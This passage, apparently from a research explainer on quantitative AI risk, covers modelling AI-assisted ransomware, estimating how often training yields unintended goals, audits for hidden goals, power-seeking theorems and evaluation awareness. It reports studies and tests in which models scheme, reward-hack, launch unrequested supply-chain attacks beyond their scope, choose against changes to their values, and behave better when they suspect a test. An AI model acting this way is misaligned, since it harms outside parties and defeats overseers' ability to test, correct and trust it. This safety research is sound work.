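*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to a state stealing weapons designs. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The paper breaks that probability into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups hackers' methods by purpose, and keeps only the steps whose failure would stop the attack.

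The scenario they worked out in most detail concerns ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. A group of about ten professional criminals attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees by exploiting a flaw in one of its public web applications. The group then steals the company's data and encrypts its files. Without AI, the attempt has to pass nine uncertain steps and succeeds 6.4% of the time. The yearly damage is therefore

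10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The $0.8 million consists of about $650,000 in recovery costs and $165,000 in ransom. Most of these inputs come from security companies' reports, whose figures differ. Estimates of the average ransom in recent years range from about $550,000 to several million dollars, partly because some surveys cover only each company's worst incident. The researchers used $550,000 and assumed that 30% of victims pay.

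The table below gives the most likely value for each of the five steps where AI might make a clear difference, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. The other four steps keep their original values here. The researchers didn't ask for new estimates for those steps, because attackers already succeed at them at least 85% of the time.

| Step | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
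|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access: get in through the web application | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Execution: run malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Privilege escalation: gain an administrator's rights | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
| Lateral movement: spread to other machines | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Impact: encrypt files and disable backups | 80% (60–90%) | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
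| Four other steps combined | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Product | 6.4% | 10% | 13% |

Small improvements at individual steps together raise the attacker's chance of success by more than half with the AI of October 2025, and double it with the stronger AI.

### One step in detail

The probability of gaining initial access starts at 60%, and even this number is partly a guess. The researchers found detailed reports on software vulnerabilities, but none that gave the chance that an exploit attempt would succeed. They judged 60% most likely, with a wide range around it, because attackers choose vulnerabilities with reliable attack code and small companies are often slow to install updates.

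To estimate the effect of AI, they used BountyBench, a collection of real vulnerabilities for which software projects had offered rewards. They ranked its tasks by difficulty and chose several as markers. They then asked experts how likely the criminals would be to get in if their AI could reliably do every task up to a given marker but usually failed at harder ones. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then answered again.

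The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each expert had to produce 50 sets of estimates per round, covering ten parameters with five markers for each, which was practical for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts. The AI columns in the table come from the simulated group.

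For initial access, the simulated experts put the most likely value at 66% with the AI of October 2025. If nothing else in the scenario changed, this would raise yearly damage from $102 million to $113 million. Across the experts' full range, from 18% to 93%, yearly damage would run from $30 million to $158 million. AI's estimated effect on this step therefore raises damage by about a tenth, while uncertainty about the step changes damage by a factor of about five.

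Multiplying the most likely values, as in the table, is only a rough guide, because the most likely value of a lopsided distribution is not its average. For quantities such as costs, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. If recovery costs could run from $0.3 million to $1.5 million and were most likely to be $0.65 million, the average would be $0.73 million. For probabilities they fit a similar curve between 0 and 1.

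A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the curves by repeated random draws, as the interactive version of Carlsmith's model does. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the answer is. Within each round, the simulation takes all its values from the same expert, so another expert's optimism doesn't offset that expert's general pessimism about AI.

This accounts for one kind of shared cause but not others. For instance, the number of attackers in these models does not depend on the probability of success, although more criminals would presumably join in if attacks succeeded more often. The curves also describe uncertainty about averages. Murray and colleagues warn that the curves probably understate the risk where a few extreme attacks cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling such attacks separately.

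### Does the score support the probability?

The arithmetic is easy to check, but the link between a benchmark score and a criminal's chance of success is much harder to verify and has several weak points.

Real systems don't match the AI that the experts were asked about. OpenAI's coding agent, using its o3 model, was the best system on BountyBench that the researchers knew of, and it found five of the vulnerabilities. These ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 among 47 tasks ordered from easiest to hardest. The ranks add up to 113, and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the agent as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones, which means the experts were estimating the effect of an AI with different abilities from the one tested.

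Some parameters also have no suitable benchmark. The researchers used Cybench for the chance that a victim pays the ransom, because it includes cryptography puzzles and strong encryption might matter in negotiations. But a model that is good at code may be no better at bargaining. Many of the experts found it hard to generalise from the puzzles to this parameter, and their estimates differed more here than for almost any other probability.

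Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of these parameters, so the estimates rest on judgement. Their human experts sometimes struggled with the task. One gave a value that was a third of the starting estimate without AI, apparently having overlooked that estimate, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. For initial access, workshop participants broadly agreed that an AI able to do the hardest tasks could raise the probability of success to close to 100%, because those tasks involve exploiting the kind of flaw that lets an attacker in. The simulated experts' most likely value was 77%.

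In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases total damage could be more than ten times larger than the simulated experts'. The other eight scenarios have no human estimates to compare with.

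Some of the simulated experts' results also look like artefacts. In two of the nine scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, current AI appears to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools could slow down skilled attackers. But part of the apparent fall in risk arises because they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

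The researchers tested parts of the process. Before sending twelve starting probabilities to an expert reviewer, they changed three of them and the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. They also found that the simulated experts estimated nearly the same uplift whether they were given an AI's score on Cybench or on BountyBench. The first result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer and concerns probabilities for a world without AI. The second shows that the simulated experts are consistent, but their estimates could still be wrong.

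### Why not ask the experts for the total?

Critics object that the approach starts from measurements but relies on expert judgement at the most important step. They argue that if judgement is unavoidable, experts should examine the new model, with everything testers know about it, and estimate the yearly damage directly, because two benchmark scores leave out most of that information.

A direct estimate could also include effects that the multiplication leaves out. Criminals attack more when attacks become more profitable, companies spend more on security when they lose money, and governments may intervene if losses become very large. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree with how the model combines the steps. The model's designers chose that structure, and the final distribution does not account for the possibility that the structure is wrong.

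Murray and colleagues accept that the method depends on judgement, and point out that nuclear engineers rely on expert estimates too. They would prefer controlled trials that compare attackers with and without AI, but such trials are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one on a state intelligence service. Trials can also test only existing systems, whereas experts can be asked about a score that no system has reached yet. The methodology paper argues that splitting a broad question into narrow ones makes it easier to answer well, because the expert has fewer factors to weigh at once. It concedes that narrow questions miss some routes to the same harm, which an expert might have allowed for in a broader estimate.

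The critics have the better case on the total. Two sets of estimators can differ more than tenfold on the same scenario, so the dollar figure is of very little use to a company deciding whether to release a model, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The estimates for the separate steps are more useful. Someone who thinks the total is too low can point to the 77% for initial access and explain why it should be higher, which is impossible with a single figure for yearly damage. A security team can also see which steps still stop most attacks.

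Checking the predictions against events would be better still. Murray and colleagues want to register forecasts before other researchers run trials of AI-assisted hacking, then compare them with the results. This will work only if the predicted effect is large. The simulated experts' estimate implies that the AI of October 2025 multiplies an attacker's chance of gaining initial access by 1.1, and a trial as imprecise as the one in biology could not distinguish that from no effect. One of their ransomware models predicts a larger effect: the number of attacks per group will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies that track these groups should be able to see whether this happens, but the cause will be hard to establish because attackers' tools will be changing at the same time.

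Murray and colleagues think the method could extend to loss of control, but note that such scenarios have no baseline. Criminals were attacking companies long before they had AI, so the experts had years of incidents to start from. They have no record of escapes to adjust upwards for the invented company's agent. There is also no criminal group whose yearly attempts they could count, so the model would need an estimate of how often the agent itself would try to escape.

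## Can the chance that an AI system pursues goals of its own be estimated in advance?

The invented company's table listed a 2% chance that its agent would copy itself out unprompted within the year. That figure combines the chance that training left the agent with a goal its developers did not intend and the chance that the agent would act on that goal. A 10% chance of having such a goal and a 20% chance of acting on it give 2%, as do a 2% chance of having the goal and a 100% chance of acting on it.

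The precautions a company needs depend on whether copies of its AI agent would try to escape independently or because they all share a goal. Suppose the company runs 1,000 copies. If each copy independently has a 2% chance of trying to escape, about 20 will try, and catching the earliest attempts gives the company time to stop the rest. If there is instead a 2% chance that training gave every copy a goal that always leads to escape attempts, the company will most likely see no attempts, but if the copies do have that goal, all 1,000 will try.

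People who talk about the chance that an AI develops its own goals may mean any of three quantities:

| Quantity | Question | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence rate | How often does a training method produce a system with unintended goals? | Many systems trained by the same method, and a reliable way to tell which of them have such goals |
| Propensity | How often does a given model act on such goals? | Many trials of that model in situations that represent its real use |
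| Probability of a hidden goal | How confident should someone be that a given model has one? | A starting probability, and the rates at which an audit finds real goals and reports false ones |

Suppose the company could train its agent 100 times by the same method, and ten of the resulting agents had an unintended goal. The emergence rate would be about 10%. If one of those ten acted on its goal in 5 of 1,000 jobs, its propensity would be 0.5%. The company has actually trained only one agent and does not know whether it has an unintended goal. If the company knew the emergence rate, it should start with a 10% probability that this agent has such a goal and adjust that probability as test results come in.

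### How often does training produce unintended goals?

Measuring the emergence rate directly would require training the same system many times, varying only random elements such as the order of the data, and counting how often the resulting model pursues goals of its own. Frontier models are too expensive to train repeatedly in this way. A company normally completes one full training run and changes the data, methods and model size before the next, so it does not repeat the experiment. A few good outcomes would not show that the rate is low, because a method that produces a misaligned system half the time would still produce three aligned ones in a row one time in eight. Testing the finished model more thoroughly does not solve this problem, because even a million conversations with it provide evidence about only one training run.

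Researchers can repeat training on smaller models. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) on narrow material makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used three deliberately misaligned models, one fine-tuned on medicine, one on finance and one on sports. Each model answered 168 questions outside its training subject, eight times each. The medicine model's answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time, the finance model's 34.5% and the sports model's 27.3%.

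Each percentage is a share of one model's 1,344 answers, so it measures that model's propensity, not an emergence rate. All three models had the problem because their makers intended it, so the emergence rate under ordinary training remains unknown. Researchers can use test models like these to show that a kind of misalignment is possible, study how it develops, and test detection methods.

Any such rate also depends on the score at which researchers count an answer as misaligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) tested thresholds between 50 and 90. The share of answers that counted as misaligned changed, but the comparison between models before and after fine-tuning held up across four models and three tasks. The paper averages its results over three training runs with different random seeds, which is more than a frontier developer can manage but far too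 few to estimate how often a training method goes wrong. Small-scale replications are therefore better for comparing training methods than for estimating how often each one goes wrong.

Fine-tuning experiments may also show whether misalignment can be predicted. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and could use it to predict their alignment scores on those questions afterward. The researchers also varied the learning schedule for one dataset and found no strong examples of runs that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned. If outcomes vary little from run to run, a few small runs could be informative. But that finding covers one kind of fine-tuning, and a frontier model goes through many stages of training that may interact.

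Ordinary training could cause similar damage without anyone choosing harmful material. Companies train models on tasks scored by a program, and a model can learn to get a high score without doing the task, for example by altering the tests that check its code. This is called reward hacking. Training that repeatedly rewards cheating resembles narrow fine-tuning on misconduct, and the model might generalise from it in the same way.

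An analyst could split the reward hacking route into two parameters. The first is the chance that training rewards a substantial amount of cheating, which a developer can estimate by searching its training records. The second is the chance that this cheating then grows into broader unintended goals. Researchers could study the second by letting many copies of a small model cheat to different degrees and testing each copy on unrelated tasks. If the two chances were 40% and 10%, reward hacking would contribute 4 percentage points to the emergence rate. The 40% could come from the developer's own data, but the 10% would come from small models, and nobody knows how that chance changes with model size.

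### How strongly does a system pursue a goal?

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its abilities to bring about a particular outcome even as circumstances change. A model that pursues a harmful outcome in this way is more worrying than one that occasionally gives a harmful answer. Researchers have defined goal-directedness mathematically in at least two ways.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of a system's actions. One assumes that the system pursues the goal with some level of skill, and the other assumes that it acts at random:

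MEG = average of [log P(action, if pursuing the goal) − log P(action, if random)]

The calculation uses whichever level of skill predicts the actions best. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives that move a probability of 80%, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. A prediction of random choice gives −0.69, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because avoiding cheese is just as predictable as seeking it.

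When the goal is unknown, an algorithm can search a set of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. An auditor looking for unintended goals would need a search like this, but it covers only outcomes that the auditor has thought to record. If the mouse is heading for a warm corner and the researchers track only the cheese, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that a low score does not prove that a system lacks goals. Scores also depend on the situation, so two nearly identical systems can receive very different scores if one early difference leads them into different surroundings.

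In a small simulated world, they also found that even a perfect agent's score for reaching its goal fell as the goal became easier to reach. When many kinds of behaviour lead to success, success is weak evidence of what a system is aiming for. This makes it harder to detect a hidden goal that ordinary good behaviour also serves. If a system's goal is to be deployed and helpful answers get it deployed, its answers alone may not distinguish it from a system whose only goal is to help.

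Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses abilities it is known to have:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. The researchers first test how accurately it can measure a single block, then simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured that well throughout. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, full use of its ability would give 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75.

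Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, and most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, even though most then built worse towers than they could have. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly general trait. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still performed below its abilities.

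The experiment measures pursuit of a goal that the prompt assigns, which is its main limitation for a risk model. Everitt and colleagues say that they do not measure pursuit of any other goal, such as one acquired in training. They note that training may have taught models to keep answers short, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score could therefore mean that a model pursues goals weakly in general or that it is pursuing a different one. A high score shows that the model would be persistent if it had an unintended goal, which makes such a goal more dangerous but no more likely to exist.

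Researchers can also look inside a model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, published in 2026, studied a language model finding its way across a grid. It combined tests of behaviour with probes, simple programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes tested whether that activity contained information about the goal. The researchers knew the goal because they had set it. According to the paper, there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents.

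### Do language models have stable preferences?

Another approach is to ask a model many questions about what it would prefer and check whether the answers fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to choose one outcome from each pair. The researchers swapped the order of the options, repeated the questions, and fitted a score to every outcome using

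P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average score, σ is how much that score varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If x scores 1 point more than y on average and both have a σ of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. A preference cycle occurs when a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

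Some of the preferences were worrying. GPT-4o's choices implied that its own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American, and larger models tended to choose against future changes to their values. But larger models also tended to choose against outcomes that would give an AI coercive power over people, with some exceptions. Given the trend with size, small-scale replications could mislead, because a small model may lack the consistent preferences that a frontier model trained in the same way would have.

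Consistent answers to survey questions do not show that a preference affects anything else the model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven newer models. The researchers measured each model's preferences in much the same way, and the fitted scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate text. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

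A panel of other language models compared the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), no better than chance. The models could have written better, because work written after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons. When success would fund a plainly harmful cause, the work won 40.5% of comparisons against work with no cause attached.

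That last result, however, shows that a task's purpose can affect how well a model does it. The researchers expected that companies had trained the models against the harmful causes, whereas the preferences in the main test came from the models' own rankings. Putting effort into a writing task is also quite different from directly bringing about an outcome, for example by escaping. Still, the experiment is good evidence against treating a preference score as a propensity without checking it against behaviour.

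Some measured preferences are also weak or change with the setting. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) swapped the order of two options to see whether a model was responding to their content or their position. Position never determined the choice in 1,260 comparisons where one option was clearly better, but it did 42% of the time when the options were equally good. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that preferences shift substantially with a model's deployment context, and concluded that a model has a family of stances instead of one fixed system of values. Preferences measured in a bare chat window may therefore differ from those of the same model running a company's servers.

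### How often does a model go beyond its instructions?

Propensity is easier to measure when researchers watch what a model does. They can put it in the same situation many times and count how often it schemes, but the rate depends heavily on the situation they choose. In *SchemeArena* (2026), four models that were given an explicit long-term goal schemed in 74% to 81% of trials. Pressure without such a goal raised the rate by only 2 to 8.5 percentage points over trials with neither. All four models are now old. Because the researchers supplied the goal, the experiment shows how readily the models would scheme for a goal they already had.

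Two tests of the same newer models can give very different results. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported how often two OpenAI models in a simulation carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) that nobody had requested, against targets outside their assigned scope. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this happened in 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber activity were off for this test.

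OpenAI's own test ranked the models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Socket sells protection against supply chain attacks, but the figures it quotes are OpenAI's. On the other test, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to exceed its limits. Both results could be accurate, because the tests covered different situations.

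To get one number for a risk model, an analyst would have to weight each situation by how often it will occur in use:

overall propensity = sum of (share of jobs of each type × rate for that type)

If 1% of Astra's jobs resembled the institute's simulation and the rest carried no risk, the overall rate would be about 0.3%. If 10% did, it would be 2.9%. The test measured the 29.2% rate within the simulation, but the share of jobs that resemble it depends on customers who have not started using the model yet. The rate may also differ in real jobs if the model can detect that it is being tested.

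Even a well-measured rate of unrequested attacks may not show how often a system acts on unintended goals. The institute has also seen agents act outside their limits on the live internet. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, affecting real people and organisations, with no known harm. Estimating a propensity from this count would also require the number of opportunities the agents had to act this way. According to IT Brief UK, the institute attributed the behaviour to the agent's persistent pursuit of its assigned objective.

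An agent that breaks rules to finish its assigned job is dangerous, and its attacks belong in a risk model, but it should behave differently from an agent with its own goal. If the operator changes the assignment, the rule-breaking should change direction or stop, whereas an agent with its own goal would keep returning to the same outcome across unrelated jobs. Testers could look for this by giving a model many different assignments in the same environment and checking whether its unsanctioned actions have anything in common. Repeating a single type of assignment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

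### How likely is it that a particular model has a hidden goal?

Developers can have a team audit a model for hidden goals. To test how well auditors do this, researchers can train a model to pursue a secret goal and conceal it, then ask a separate team to identify the goal. The auditors may question the model, search its training data or examine its internal activity. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count how often auditors succeed. Taylor and colleagues used a similar design in their sandbagging games, but planted underperformance instead of a goal.

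Suppose that an audit finds a hidden goal 75% of the time when there is one, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is not. Suppose also that, before the audit, the company gives its agent a 10% probability of having a hidden goal. All three numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 such agents, 100 would have a hidden goal, and the audit would find it in 75 and miss it in 25. Of the other 900, the audit would wrongly flag 45 and clear 855. It would therefore clear 880 agents in total, of which 25 have a hidden goal. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a clean audit is

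(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.025 / 0.88 ≈ 2.8%

A clean audit lowers the probability that the system pursues goals of its own from 10% to about 3%. A failed audit raises it to 62.5% (75 out of 120).

A second clean audit would lower the probability to about 0.8% if its mistakes were independent of the first audit's. If both teams used the same methods and missed the same goals, the probability would stay close to 3%. Repeating the same kind of audit is therefore much less informative than trying a different kind.

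The result also depends on the starting probability and the detection rate. The table shows the probability of a hidden goal after a clean audit, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%.

| Starting probability | Audit detects 75% of goals | Audit detects 25% | Audit detects 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 20.8% | 44.1% | 48.6% |

People who begin far apart will still be far apart after a clean audit.

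Estimating the detection rate takes many audits. If the 75% came from three successes in four attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The probability of a hidden goal after a clean audit would then range from nearly 9% to less than 0.1%, even if everyone agreed on the starting figure. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure because researchers need models that definitely have no hidden goal. The obvious candidates are ordinary models, but those are the ones people want to audit. If auditors report an unplanted goal in one of them, the organisers cannot be sure the report is wrong.

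Even with better data on planted goals, the detection rate might not apply to goals that nobody planted. Researchers usually plant a goal that they can describe in a sentence, because otherwise they could not grade the auditors' answers. An unplanned goal might be vaguer, or affect behaviour only in rare circumstances. Planting a goal may require special training material, which leaves traces that an auditor can find, while an unplanned goal could arise from data that looks harmless. Auditors in such an exercise may also know there is something to find, and search harder than in a routine check. They may never look at the outcome that matters, like the researchers who tracked only the cheese.

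Auditors might also detect unplanned goals more often than planted ones, because researchers often train their test models to hide the planted goal, while a model that picked up a goal by accident may hide it badly or not try to hide it. This is plausible for today's weaker models but much less so for a capable schemer, which is the case that the risk models are mostly about. Researchers could plant many kinds of goal, by different methods, in models of different sizes to see whether the detection rate is at least stable across these cases. If it drops sharply from one kind of planted goal to another, researchers should not expect it to hold for an unplanned one.

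### Can theory supply the starting probability?

The emergence rate is the natural starting probability for an audit, but nobody can measure it for a frontier model. Some researchers have therefore looked for mathematical reasons to expect that AI systems with almost any goal would seek power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, examines two of the best-known attempts. He argues that neither strongly supports the claim that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity.

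Alexander Turner and colleagues published one of these theorems in 2021. It concerns an agent that moves between states, each with a reward, and always takes the best route. The theorem shows that for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the best choice is the one that keeps more options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three states, any of which it can stay in forever. If it cares only about the long run, it will head for the state with the highest reward. That state is shutdown in only a quarter of the shuffles, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other three quarters. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

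The 75% in this example is a share of possible reward arrangements. It equals the probability that a real system avoids shutdown only if training is equally likely to produce every arrangement. If in 99% of cases training produced an arrangement that favours shutdown, the agent would avoid shutdown in the other 1%, and the theorem would still be true. Thorstad objects that the theorem assumes almost nothing about the people who design the system, although their choice of what to reward determines the outcome.

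He also shows that the count depends on how someone draws the diagram. In his example, a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 30 states and the room still has three, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 91% of the shuffles. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now choose Dreamland. Thorstad thinks a defender of the theorem has two options. One is to say that a sophisticated agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same, but then counting states no longer predicts behaviour. The other is to accept that the agent would go to Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make it safe.

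The earlier theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), divides the universe into regions. An agent that does not care about a region will take its resources whenever it can use them better elsewhere, and one that cares a little will do the same if the gain outweighs its concern. Thorstad accepts this but finds it unsurprising, because the result depends on how much weight the agent gives to the region where people live, which the theorem takes as an input. With a large enough weight, the agent would move resources towards people instead.

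Thorstad argues more broadly that a goal can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it by every possible means. Money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support a prediction of catastrophe, a theorem would have to show that AI systems are likely to seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The two theorems reach weaker conclusions, about keeping options open, avoiding shutdown or trading off resources.

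Thorstad is right that the theorems do not determine a probability, but his argument does not show that the probability is low. He suggests that designers could easily give people a large weight. That fits a model in which the designer enters the weight as a number, but it fits language models poorly because their developers shape values indirectly through training. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, narrow changes to the training material had broad effects on behaviour, which suggests that developers cannot control values precisely.

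Thorstad also cites evidence that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, and larger models' tendency to choose against coercive power partly supports him. But Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason not to assume that a model will act on its stated preferences, whether reassuring or alarming.

The theorems can still help a risk analyst reason about what a system would do if it consistently pursued an unintended goal, because they identify conditions under which a wide range of goals would lead an agent to resist shutdown or take resources. To estimate a probability, the analyst also has to know which goals training tends to produce. For frontier models, that is still a judgement informed by small-scale experiments.

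## How well do tests before release predict how often a model misbehaves in use?

A risk model needs the rate at which a system will misbehave across everything people use it for, which ordinary safety tests are not designed to measure. Testers write prompts by hand, generate them with another model, or reuse ones that caused trouble in past conversations. These methods are good for finding faults but give little indication of how often users will encounter them.

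A model's rate of misbehavior in tests can be far higher than its rate in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff, gives figures for GPT-5.4, which the company released in March 2026. One of OpenAI's tests uses hard prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 gave a disallowed answer to 16.9% of the prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In real use, automated graders flagged 13.7 of every 100,000 replies for violence and 110.2 for sexual content. Violence was the more common problem in the test, but sexual content was eight times as common in use. The test rate was about 1,200 times the real rate for violence and about 60 times for sexual content, so no single conversion factor would give the real rate for both.

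Tests also cover only the failures that someone thought of. Bengio and colleagues describe models that became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, after researchers fine-tuned them to sound warm. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Rewording a harmful request in the past tense can also get around a model's safety training, so a test that uses only the usual wording would miss this failure.

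### What happens when a model notices the test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change its behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it suspects nothing and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs, testers will measure a rate of 2.8%. If it suspects one in only 5% of real jobs, the rate in use will be about 9.6%, more than three times as high.

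Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test. They can also search its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for remarks about tests, or train a probe to distinguish tests from real use based on the model's internal activity. These methods can disagree. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared probes with written remarks in six open-weight models. Given one test prompt and one real conversation, the best probe for each model picked out the test more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test showed no written sign of awareness, and the probe's score barely predicted which answers showed any.

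A probe meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested may partly be detecting the benchmark's format instead. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) warns that format can dominate the signal, and recommends comparing prompts that have the same meaning but differ in how much they look like a test.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published early evidence from OpenAI's o3 model that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. The model occasionally wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" in its reasoning, and these affected how often it misbehaved. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) traced the remarks back through o3's training. The share of alignment test runs containing them rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage that was meant to improve the model's capabilities and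 included no alignment tests.

Researchers can also change a model's awareness of being tested directly and measure the effect on its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Its normal test results therefore probably made it look safer than it was.

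Awareness of being tested does not always make a model behave better. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on a set of safety prompts. When the model interpreted a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it interpreted the prompt as a test of its limits. Tests could therefore make one model look safer than it is in use and another look less safe, even if both have the same overall level of awareness.

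Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test fails to correct for this if the model can act on a suspicion without writing it down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that monitoring the model's output would then systematically miss the problem. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a case where this matters. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of runs late in capability training to 0.7% in the released model. Reasoning about rewards and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% over the same period. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop mentioning oversight.

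Telling the model that the situation is real may not work either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker more often when a prompt looks like a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. Making the test itself realistic is more promising. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish real transcripts from those produced in a UK AI Security Institute test environment.

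### Replaying real conversations

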